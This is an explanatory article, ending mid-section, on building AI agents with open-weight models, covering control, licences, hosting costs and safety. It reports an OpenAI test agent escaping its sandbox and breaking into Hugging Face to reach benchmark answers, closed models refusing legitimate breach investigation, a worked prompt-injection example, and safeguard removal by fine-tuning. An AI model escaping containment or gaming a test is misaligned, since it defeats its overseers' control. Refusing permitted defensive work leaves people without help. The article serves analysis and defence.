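# Open-weight models as the basis for AI agents: control, integration and safety

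## What an open-weight agent is and who controls it

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a bank's payment interface. The model outputs an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which outputs the next action. An open-weight agent uses a model that anyone can run after downloading its weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. Providers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, keep the weights on machines they control, and customers send requests to those machines over the internet.

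Who holds the weights matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can mistakenly make a payment, delete a file or move a robot arm. Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

Three parties have some control over an agent. The developer trains the model and releases it. The provider runs the model as a service and can log or block its use, or withdraw access. The operator builds or runs the agent and sets its task and permissions. One company often fills two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it sells access to its own models.

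### One turn of the loop

If a joinery firm with a dozen staff uses an agent to read the office inbox and pay suppliers' invoices, the firm is the operator. The harness is the program that connects the model to everything else. It runs the loop, stores the agent's memory and controls which tools and permissions the agent has. AI Security Ops' *Open Weight Models and Open Source Harnesses*, a podcast episode from the security company Black Hills Information Security, gives Hermes, OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex as examples, and its hosts attribute much of an agent's risk to the harness.

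A timber merchant emails an invoice for £1,840. The harness assembles one long text from the firm's standing instructions, a description of each tool, a record of what the agent has done so far, and the new email. The model uses that text to produce a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its details. Here, the call names the payment tool and gives the amount, account number and reference.

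No money has moved yet, because a model of this kind outputs only text, which has no effect until the harness acts on it. The harness first checks whether its rules allow this agent to use the payment tool, whether the sum is below the firm's limit of £2,000, and whether the account number matches the one on file for the timber merchant. If a check fails, the harness returns an error to the model or asks a person. If every check passes, the harness contacts the bank, using a key that the model never needs to see. It then adds the bank's confirmation to the record and sends the lengthened text back to the model, and the next turn begins. The model may now call the accounts program to mark the invoice as paid, or end the loop by writing a closing message to the owner.

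The model's weights normally stay the same while the agent runs. Anything the agent appears to remember from last week comes from files that the harness keeps and feeds back to the model.

### What the weights are and how people change them

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines AI weights as the values a model has learned in training, which work with its architecture to turn an input into an output. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations, and the weights are the numbers those calculations use. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs. The weights are stored on disk as very large files. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

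Anyone who has the files can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. The joinery firm could fine-tune a model on a few thousand invoices that its bookkeeper has already sorted, to teach it to book oak boards under materials and saw blades under tools. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they run it on their own machines, set its limits and keep the resulting weights.

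Quantisation is a cruder change that stores each weight at lower precision, so that the model takes up less memory. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 27 billion weights. They fill about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but about 13.5 at four bits, which fits on one high-end desktop graphics card. The joinery firm could then run its invoice agent on a computer in the office, though nearly every weight would have a rounding error. The largest models are still too big for an office computer. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, and KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) gives the size of its smallest official version, at about four bits a weight, as 626 gigabytes. Running it takes at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type.

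### Open weights, open source and restricted licences

People often use "open source" and "open weights" interchangeably. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as open source and explains that in AI the term mainly refers to open weights. The Open Source Initiative has a stricter standard. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that everyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Releasing the weights alone does not meet that standard. The developer must also publish the complete code for training and running the system, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must fully describe even the data it cannot share.

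Few developers do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the definition requires. It also mentions a full release by a Swiss public consortium, which published the weights, data and training code of a national model. With weights alone, the joinery firm could run, test and alter its model, but could not find out what data the model was trained on or train an equivalent from scratch.

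Licences add a separate restriction. Some developers use the standard MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, while others write their own. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu), compared the terms of five Chinese developers and found the new conditions aimed mostly at large companies that sell access to the models. Under the licence of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, such a company needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in twelve months from all sources. Because the threshold counts all revenue, a cloud company with billions in revenue may need an agreement as soon as it starts selling access, while a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from serving K3 does not need one. The joinery firm would not need one either, because it would use the model only for its own invoices.

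The table lists some of the main open-weight models available for agents in late 2026. The licence terms for GLM-5.3 come from *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家 (IT Home).

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 4 November 2026 | Moonshot's own |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1 December 2026 | Amazon's own; hosting companies with revenue above $20 million need a contract |
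| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 28 August 2026 | Z.ai's own; companies with turnover above $10 billion need a security review before they offer it as a service |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 13 August 2026 (updated version) | MIT |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba (China) | By August 2026 | Alibaba's own; hosting companies and makers of coding or office assistants need an agreement above $50 million in revenue |
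| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax (China) | June 2026 | MiniMax's own; products that earn more than $20 million a year need authorisation |

Amazon (2026), in *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, presents Ergo as a model built for company agents and software work, and shows it sorting a weekend's customer email from a single prompt. Its comparison of open-weight models also includes Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open, Beam, Inkling 2 Small and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among all open-weight models on 3 December and Ergo first among American ones. Raschka also measured a release lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Release lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model to match it on a given set of tests. Open-weight models are already widely used on at least one service, OpenRouter, which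 passes requests on to many different models. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten that processed the most text there in August 2026.

A licence can forbid people to alter a model, but it can't technically prevent them from doing so. Amazon's terms forbid users to deliberately bypass Ergo's safety measures, yet KIberblick reported one day after the release that copies altered in this way were circulating on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights. Amazon may have a legal claim against whoever made or uses those copies, but it has no technical means of stopping the copies from running.

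### Three ways to run the invoice agent

The joinery firm can connect its harness to a closed model, rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, or self-host an open-weight model. A hosting company runs the weights on its own machines and charges for use. Self-hosting means the firm runs the weights on hardware it owns or rents, with no model provider in between. The harness and the invoices can stay the same in all three cases. The table shows who has which powers over the model and its use in each case.

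| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the weights | Developer | Host, in the copy it runs; anyone, in a copy of their own | Firm |
| Fix the version | Provider, which can also replace or retire it | Host, though the firm can look for the same version elsewhere | Firm |
| See the emails and invoices | Provider and firm | Host and firm | Firm |
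| Keep logs | Provider, of requests and outputs; firm, of the agent's actions | Host, of requests and outputs; firm, of the agent's actions | Firm |
| Block an action | Provider, by refusing a request or closing the account; firm, in the harness | Host, by the same means; firm, in the harness | Firm, in the harness |
| Patch a fault | Provider, for all its customers at once | Developer, by releasing new weights; host, by installing them or adding a filter | Firm, by installing new weights, fine-tuning or changing the harness |
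| Withdraw the model | Provider | Host, from its own service only | Firm |

Some outsiders keep some control whichever column applies. The bank can refuse a payment, and the firm's email provider can read the invoices before any model does.

The table's middle column includes both hosts and resellers. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, by 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology), explains the difference. A host such as Together AI or DigitalOcean runs Kimi K3's weights on its own machines. A reseller only forwards each request to Moonshot or to another company that runs the model, so the joinery firm's invoices would pass through two companies, one of which the firm may never have heard of. If the firm buys Kimi from Moonshot directly, developer and provider are the same company again, and Moonshot has nearly every power in the table's first column. The firm's remaining advantage is that it can switch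 to another provider of the same model. Contracts can further blur the line between developer and provider. When Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a share of their revenue from K3, the parties still had to settle which usage data Moonshot would receive.

Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, or download the same weights and run them on their own hardware. According to KIberblick, Amazon says that Bedrock neither stores customers' data nor trains on it, but requests from Bedrock's European regions may go to data centres anywhere in the world. Bedrock customers rely on Amazon to keep its promise about their data. A firm that runs the model on its own machines has no model provider to trust, but if it rents the machines, it still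 depends on their owner.

Moving between the columns can take little work on the harness, but the hardware is a larger obstacle. Moonshot AI's download page gives the commands for serving Kimi K3.1 Pro with vLLM, a free program for running models. The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a harness written for that format may need little more than a new address.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lack of provider control over open-weight models as both a benefit and a risk. Operators get a model that no provider can change or retire. But once the weights are released, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or recall the model.

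### Hijacking and safeguards

Suppose a criminal sends the joinery firm an email that looks like a reminder from the timber merchant. In white type on a white background, the criminal adds that the merchant has changed banks and that the agent should pay the £1,840 into the new account today. Planting instructions in material that an agent reads, so that it acts for the attacker, is called agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the owner's instructions and the criminal's email as parts of one text and has no certain way of distinguishing which parts it should obey. The criminal doesn't need access to the weights or to the firm's computers, so all three arrangements are vulnerable.

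Safeguards can be put in two places. A model-level safeguard is trained into the weights. For example, the developer may have trained the model to disregard orders contained in emails, or to refuse when an employee asks it to forge an invoice. This kind of safeguard comes with the downloaded files, but AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

A system-level safeguard sits outside the weights. The joinery firm's harness could hold every payment to a new account until the owner confirms it by telephone, and that rule would stop the criminal's £1,840 even if the model had acted on the hidden line. Another such safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and devices an agent can reach. In a sandbox, the invoice agent could open the inbox, the accounts and the payment tool, but nothing else on the office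 network.

The operator can put these protections in place under any of the three arrangements, but other system-level safeguards depend on a provider. A provider that serves thousands of firms may notice the same hidden line in many inboxes and filter it out for all of them, or close the account of a customer who uses its model to write such emails. A firm that self-hosts sees only its own inbox, and it takes over the patching and monitoring that a provider would otherwise do. AI Security Ops advises such firms to pay more attention to permissions, sandboxing and audit logs as their agents become more autonomous.

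## The case for building agents on models the operator controls

Some builders take on that extra work because they do not want a supplier that can read their agent's data, change its model or switch it off. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told Turing Post in May 2026 that vendors of closed models can raise prices and retire models whenever they like. He said they can also change a model "behind the scenes", so customers get worse results and cannot tell why. *Own your AI agent* (aittalam, 2026), the written version of a lecture on running agents, makes the milder argument that a commercial AI service may be perfectly good, but nobody should depend on one for everything.

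Many of the people who make this case stand to gain from it. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, and Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded Coursera, has released his own open-source agent. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. But whether the arguments are sound does not depend on who makes them, and two events in the summer of 2026 tested them.

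### Private data, a fixed version and work offline

An agent sends its model provider more text than a chatbot does. The harness resends the accumulated text on every turn, so by the time the joinery firm's agent has paid one invoice, the provider has received the timber merchant's email, the account number and the firm's own instructions several times. If the firm hosts the model itself, that text stays on machines it controls. Providers may also store what they receive. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy harms its relations with customers.

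*Agents of Change*, a Carnegie Mellon white paper (Krejsa and von Davier, 2025), counts this among the security benefits of models that run locally, but claims only that sensitive data would leave an organisation's premises less often. That limited claim is right for an agent, because the joinery firm's payment tool, for example, still has to send the account number to the bank.

A fixed version matters because builders fit a harness to one model. The joinery firm would reword its instructions and tool descriptions until the model filled in payment requests correctly, then test the result on old invoices. If the provider replaces the model, those tests lose much of their value, since the new model may read an ambiguous invoice differently. A firm with its own copy of the weights can keep running the version it tested for as long as it has the hardware, though that version's faults will remain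 until the firm addresses them.

Some of the control that builders want comes from the harness, whatever model it calls. *The Future of Agents is Open Source (part 1 of 2)*, by the investment firm Basis Set, objects that Claude Code adds its own instructions and conversation history underneath the user's, even when the user has written custom instructions for a helper agent. An open-source harness solves that problem even with a closed model. Open weights add the option of training a small model for a single step, such as condensing a long record. Basis Set expects such a model to beat a large general model at that step, at lower cost.

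Local models can also run without an internet connection and avoid the delay of sending each request to a distant data centre. For office work, the time saved is small. Suppose the invoice agent takes 50 turns to clear a morning's post, and each trip to the provider and back adds a tenth of a second, or five seconds in all. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2*, a guide to deploying that model, uses 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the typical length of an agent's output per turn. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes eight seconds to write each turn's output, or 400 seconds over the morning, so removing the network delay would save about 1% of the time. The invoice agent also gains little from working offline, because it needs a connection to receive email and reach the bank. Local models help more with a robot arm that has to correct its grip several times a second, or a machine on a ship or a farm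 with no reliable signal.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

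Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's controls to a prompting method, found by researchers at Amazon, that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and reported that weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The government let a set of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after users had had it for three days and then lost it for nineteen. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer.

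The service also came back slightly changed, with a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and the service passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that had worked smoothly on 11 June could therefore have some of its steps handled by a weaker model in July, even if its operator had changed nothing. Anthropic tells users when this happens, which partly answers Delangue's complaint about hidden changes.

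In *5 July 2026*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that access to the best American models seems to depend on the whim of whoever has the upper hand in the White House that week. For a builder, the more practical worry is how quickly access can end, since a customer who had done nothing wrong could lose the model on a Friday evening without notice.

Open weights could not have supplied a replacement for Fable 5 that June. Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2 could match Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent, but Opus 4.8 had stayed online throughout. An operator who lost Fable 5 could have switched to Opus 4.8 without leaving Anthropic and had an agent about as capable as one on GLM-5.2. Open weights would have protected that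 operator against a wider or longer order.

Downloaded weights also protect less well against governments than against providers. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. To obey such a ban, the joinery firm and any hosting company in the country would have to stop using the models, even though the files would still be on the firm's computer.

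Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, published *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* there while Fable 5 was still offline. Lambert called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model that "feels right" as a general agent in a coding harness. Earlier ones had done well on tests but disappointed in use. Lambert argued that Claude Code had driven Anthropic's record growth because no other model could really do the same work, and that GLM-5.2 was the first of many credible alternatives. The judgement rests on Lambert's own trial, community rankings and praise from other users. In the trial, GLM-5.2 helped make course material and did it well, though a session broke whenever the harness sent it an image.

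Lambert is more concerned about who ends up with the technology. He grants that the idea of an open model as strong as Mythos is frightening, but thinks it would be worse if governments banned open models now and one or two companies then owned closed models that were ten or a hundred times better. Delangue similarly warns that without open models, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the large technology companies could build AI.

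Competition also affects price. Only the provider and its approved resellers can sell a closed model, whereas many hosts can sell the same open-weight model. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, calls this a "credible right to exit" and argues that it limits what providers can charge even if open models never catch up with the best closed ones. If so, even a firm that never downloads a model benefits. Developers can set tougher terms for their next model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and, ten weeks later, GLM-5.3 under its own licence, but anyone who had GLM-5.2 could keep using it under the MIT licence.

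### Refusals during the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which then could not get closed models to help it investigate. OpenAI (2026) reports that it was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, could attack software. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters it uses in public products. The models ran in a sandbox whose only way out was a program for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program, reached the open internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running.

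Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline that Hugging Face later published. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent first took over a code-testing service that an outsider had left exposed. It used that service as a base to send a malicious dataset configuration to Hugging Face's data-processing system, which let it run its own code inside the company. It then moved on to internal networks and the store of source code. The only customer content it opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site.

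To work out what the intruder had touched, Hugging Face first gave the log to closed models over the internet. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), those guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it widened this safety margin for Fable 5.

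Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so the logs, which contained live credentials, never left the company. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) adds that Hugging Face used a version compressed to four bits. With the model's help, the investigators worked out how the agent had scrambled its stolen data and found the key in the logs. They recovered about four times as many stolen passwords and access keys as they had at first, so they knew what else to replace. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

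This firsthand account is good evidence for two of the builders' reasons, privacy and freedom from refusal. It is weaker evidence that open models are needed to stop an attack, because Hugging Face's monitoring had already raised the alarm and the team could shut the faulty component whichever model it used to read the log. The company also had processors and engineers who knew how to use them. It concluded that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

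Ng went further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), comparing AI models to hammers, whose effect depends much more on the user than on the maker, and concluding that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety. Soon afterwards, Ng reported a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). Ng's team wanted a security review of its open-source agent, OpenWorker, and tried Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out the likely lines of attack but then refused to go further. Claude Code apparently offered to continue with a less capable model. The team finished the review in OpenWorker itself, with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

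Ng can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But a provider can't easily tell whose code it is looking at, and OpenWorker's code is public, so from the provider's side refusing does have a security benefit. Ng also doesn't say what the open models found, so readers learn that the closed models stopped but not how good the alternative was.

Providers can also reduce refusals by checking who the customer is. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives security teams fuller use of its models, and invited other defenders to apply. A security company that joins in advance may avoid the refusals Hugging Face met, but it still has to send its logs to OpenAI, which decides who qualifies.

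### What it costs to run a large model

GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters. *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, the download page for a compressed version, puts the weights at 755 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 8 bits. The machine also needs room for the text that each running agent has built up, so vLLM's *GLM 5.1 FP8*, a set-up guide for the previous model of the same size, sets the minimum at 893 gigabytes. The usual choice is a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors, which have 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 in total. That leaves about 370 for the agents' text. The compressed version uses four bits, which cuts the weights to 368 gigabytes, and its makers measured no loss of quality.

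The hourly price depends heavily on who is paying. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 · Performance per Dollar* put the cost of an H200 at $1.22 an hour in July 2026 for a giant cloud company that owns its machines. A server with eight of them costs $9.76 an hour, or about $7,100 a month. An ordinary firm pays far more. *How many developers does it take to justify owning your AI?* (2026), by the AI software vendor Datasaur, estimates that two such servers cost about $1.35 million over two years. That works out to about $4.80 an hour per H200, or $38.50 an hour and $28,100 a month per server.

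Self-hosting becomes cheaper once the monthly bill for a paid service would exceed the monthly cost of the server:

break-even volume = monthly cost of self-hosting ÷ price per token of the service

Datasaur estimates that 40 developers using coding agents consume 8.4 billion tokens a month, which would cost about $1.37 million over two years with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, or $6.80 per million tokens. At that price, one server pays for itself at about 4.1 billion tokens a month, roughly what 20 developers use. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the assumptions. The engineer's pay of $275,000 a year is an estimate from IntuitionLabs, and the $1.50 in the last row is a hypothetical price.

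| Self-hosting set-up | Monthly cost | Service it replaces, per million tokens | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at a giant cloud company's own cost | $7,100 | Closed model, $6.80 | 1.0 billion tokens |
| One server at Datasaur's cost | $28,100 | Closed model, $6.80 | 4.1 billion |
| The same, plus one extra engineer | $51,000 | Closed model, $6.80 | 7.5 billion |
| Two servers at Datasaur's cost | $56,300 | Closed model, $6.80 | 8.3 billion |
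| One server at Datasaur's cost | $28,100 | Same open-weight model from a host, $1.50 | 18.7 billion |

A server's capacity is limited, however. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* measured a peak of 852 tokens a second per processor for a model of the same size. A server running constantly at that rate would process about 17.9 billion tokens a month, so it must average 23% of its peak to reach 4.1 billion. A 40-hour working week is only 24% of the hours in a week, so if the developers' agents run only in office hours, the server has to run at almost its peak rate throughout them. *How many devs*, from the research centre imec, makes the general point that a firm sizes its hardware for the busiest moment and pays for it around the clock. Firms whose agents also work through the night get much more use from the same hardware.

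SemiAnalysis measured chat. Agents are somewhat easier to serve because they resend mostly the same text each turn, and the server can reuse its earlier work on that text. NVIDIA assumes that 90% of an agent's input can be reused this way. The ceiling for agents is therefore probably higher than 17.9 billion, but a closed service that discounts repeated text would also raise the break-even volume.

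The last row of the table shows the weakest case for self-hosting. SemiAnalysis estimates that a giant cloud company can serve such a model for $0.59 per million tokens, so a host could charge $1.50 and keep a wide margin. At that price, the firm's server would have to process more than its measured peak to break even. A host can keep its machines busy at all hours by combining many customers' work, but a single firm rarely has enough work to do the same. If cost is the only concern, renting is the better choice for most firms that want a model of this size.

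The joinery firm's volume is far below all of these. If its agent handles ten invoices each working day and takes five turns per invoice, at NVIDIA's typical agent input of 64,000 tokens per turn, it uses about 68 million tokens a month. Those tokens would cost around $460 on a closed model, while a server for GLM-5.2 would cost about 60 times as much. To self-host, the firm could realistically run only a small model such as Qwen3.8-27B on the office computer, if that model turns out to read invoices well enough.

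### Renting, and the work that comes with ownership

Many supporters of open models rent them because the hardware is so expensive. Lambert tried GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness through Fireworks, a hosting company. Lambda, which rents out processors, says in *GLM 5.2* that running the model at full quality takes over a terabyte of processor memory and that a suitable system costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a comment under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether smaller companies could hope to carry out a similar investigation. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers would run GLM-5.2 well enough to do so. That may be enough for one urgent job, but not for an office running many agents.

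A firm that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company regains only part of the control. It can switch hosts, but each host still sees the firm's data and can refuse its requests. Hugging Face could have rented GLM-5.2 and perhaps avoided the refusals, but it would have been sending its credentials to another company while responding to a breach.

Adoption figures differ because they count different things. In May, Delangue guessed that 99% of AI workloads were still calls to large closed models. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among OpenRouter's top ten, but OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching between models, while most companies buy from a provider directly. In July, Delangue told a TechCrunch podcast that half of the Fortune 500 use Hugging Face and that Chinese models make up 41% of its downloads, according to Podcast Alpha's *Clem Delangue* (2026).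 A downloaded model may end up running a busy agent or never be used. Recall's *Hugging Face's CEO on why companies are done renting their AI* (2026) summarises a pattern Delangue described, in which companies experiment with closed models and switch to open ones when their use and their bills grow. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, sees the same shift, as Fortune reported that month. Amazon and Hugging Face both profit from this shift, so its direction is more believable than any particular number.

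Companies may also split an agent's work between open-weight and closed models. Lambda reports that laboratories using GLM-5.2 still used a closed model to plan and to delegate tasks to GLM-5.2. This saves money on most of the tokens, but the agent still stops working if the provider withdraws the closed model.

An operator that self-hosts takes over the provider's daily work. The consultancy ML6 says this includes spare capacity for busy periods, a backup system, updates to drivers and serving software, security reviews, and a procedure for changing models. It advises an industrial firm with €200 million in revenue and a single internal chatbot against self-hosting to save on tokens, while an insurer with €1 billion in revenue, strict data rules and several high-volume document streams might reasonably decide otherwise. Delangue told Turing Post that a closed service is like a whole car,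 with tools and sometimes several models behind one address, while open weights are only the engine, which suggests that a self-hosting operator must supply the rest.

Monitoring is probably the hardest part to replace. According to ZenML, Hugging Face's security system correctly connected the signs of the July intrusion but rated their severity too low, so it didn't call the engineer on duty and the company lost time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. The joinery firm has nobody on call, so if its agent starts paying a criminal on a Saturday, the payments might go unnoticed until the bookkeeper sees them on Monday morning.

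## The case against releasing the weights of highly capable agent models

A criminal who downloads a model gains the same independence from its provider as the joinery firm. No company reads the criminal's requests or can close the account. The case against releasing the most capable models starts from that fact and has five premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into them.
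3. Monitoring, account bans, patches and withdrawal all require control of access to the model.
4. Agents can carry out harmful tasks that once needed a skilled person.
5. Some open-weight models are capable enough to help cause severe harm, or soon will be.

If all five premises are true, a developer that publishes such a model creates a danger that it cannot later reduce. Few people dispute the premises about recall, safeguards and access, though people disagree about how much each matters. The two about capability depend on test results, which change every few months.

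### Weights that nobody can recall

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could not recall the downloaded copies. OpenAI had earlier postponed the release for more safety tests, and its research leader Aidan Clark explained that "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

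A developer can still do a little to limit a model's use after release. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that closing the download page slows the model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Neither step affects copies that criminals already have.

A developer that releases a model's weights also releases abilities that nobody has found yet. In February 2025, researchers published a set of about 1,000 worked reasoning examples. Anyone could use it to cheaply train ordinary models to reason at length, including large models whose weights had been public since 2024. Safety tests run on the day those weights were released could not have measured this ability.

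A published model may, however, become less dangerous as it ages, because software companies fix the flaws it can find and defenders get stronger models. This helps protect a web browser that updates itself every week, but it is less help to a hospital server that nobody has updated since 2021, and no help against a virus that infects people. Closed weights can also leak, but a thief has reasons to keep stolen weights to himself, whereas publication gives them to everyone at once.

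### Safeguards and control of access

Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave out the developer's content filter. Trained refusals take only slightly more work to remove. AISI found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo even training meant to resist such tampering. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They expect that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal more laborious.

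Attackers can get past some models' safeguards without retraining the models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested Z.ai's model for Anthropic and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the gap may partly reflect how little effort Z.ai put into safeguards. But because the weights are public, Z.ai can't add better safeguards to the copies people already have.

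People misuse closed models too, as defenders of open models point out. The Singapore Consensus research agenda (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) cites a competition that found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. Criminals also buy stolen access keys and prompts that defeat refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

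A provider, though, can respond after a safeguard fails. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June withdrawal covered every customer at once. Some years earlier, OpenAI told a US government agency that serving its models itself let it deal with risks it discovered after release, often in ways that would have been impossible if the weights were public. But the provider has to notice the misuse first, and its filters also block some honest users, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July.

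### How much skill an agent replaces

A chatbot can explain how to break into a company's network, but the reader still has to do it. An agent can try a stolen password, read the error message, look for another machine and try again, even if the person who started it understands none of these steps.

AISI measures this ability on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. No one defended the network, so a real company could be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so a determined attacker might get further. Bengio and colleagues say that a model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an agent than as a chatbot.

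People who track cybercriminals have been less impressed. Roye Bass, a ransomware analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios in June that attackers could now run GLM-5.2 on their own machines to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. But another researcher quoted in the same article found many AI-written exploits poor and thought that attackers who wanted to use AI at scale did not yet have the skill to do so. In mid-2026, then, an open-weight agent could take over part of a skilled attacker's work, but someone competent still had to direct the rest.

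Hardware is less of an obstacle for an attacker than for an ordinary firm, because an attacker may need a server only for a weekend, while the joinery firm would need one every working day. At Datasaur's figure of about $38.50 an hour, a server that can run GLM-5.2 costs around $920 a day, though short rentals may cost more. Using the model through a hosting company is far cheaper, and AISI estimated $46 for a run of 100 million tokens, but the host can log the requests and close the account.

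The computing power an attacker needs depends on the crime. Getting instructions for making a weapon, and some help when an experiment fails, takes very little, but running thousands of agents that attack companies at once takes many processors, which public weights do not supply.

### Whether today's models are capable enough

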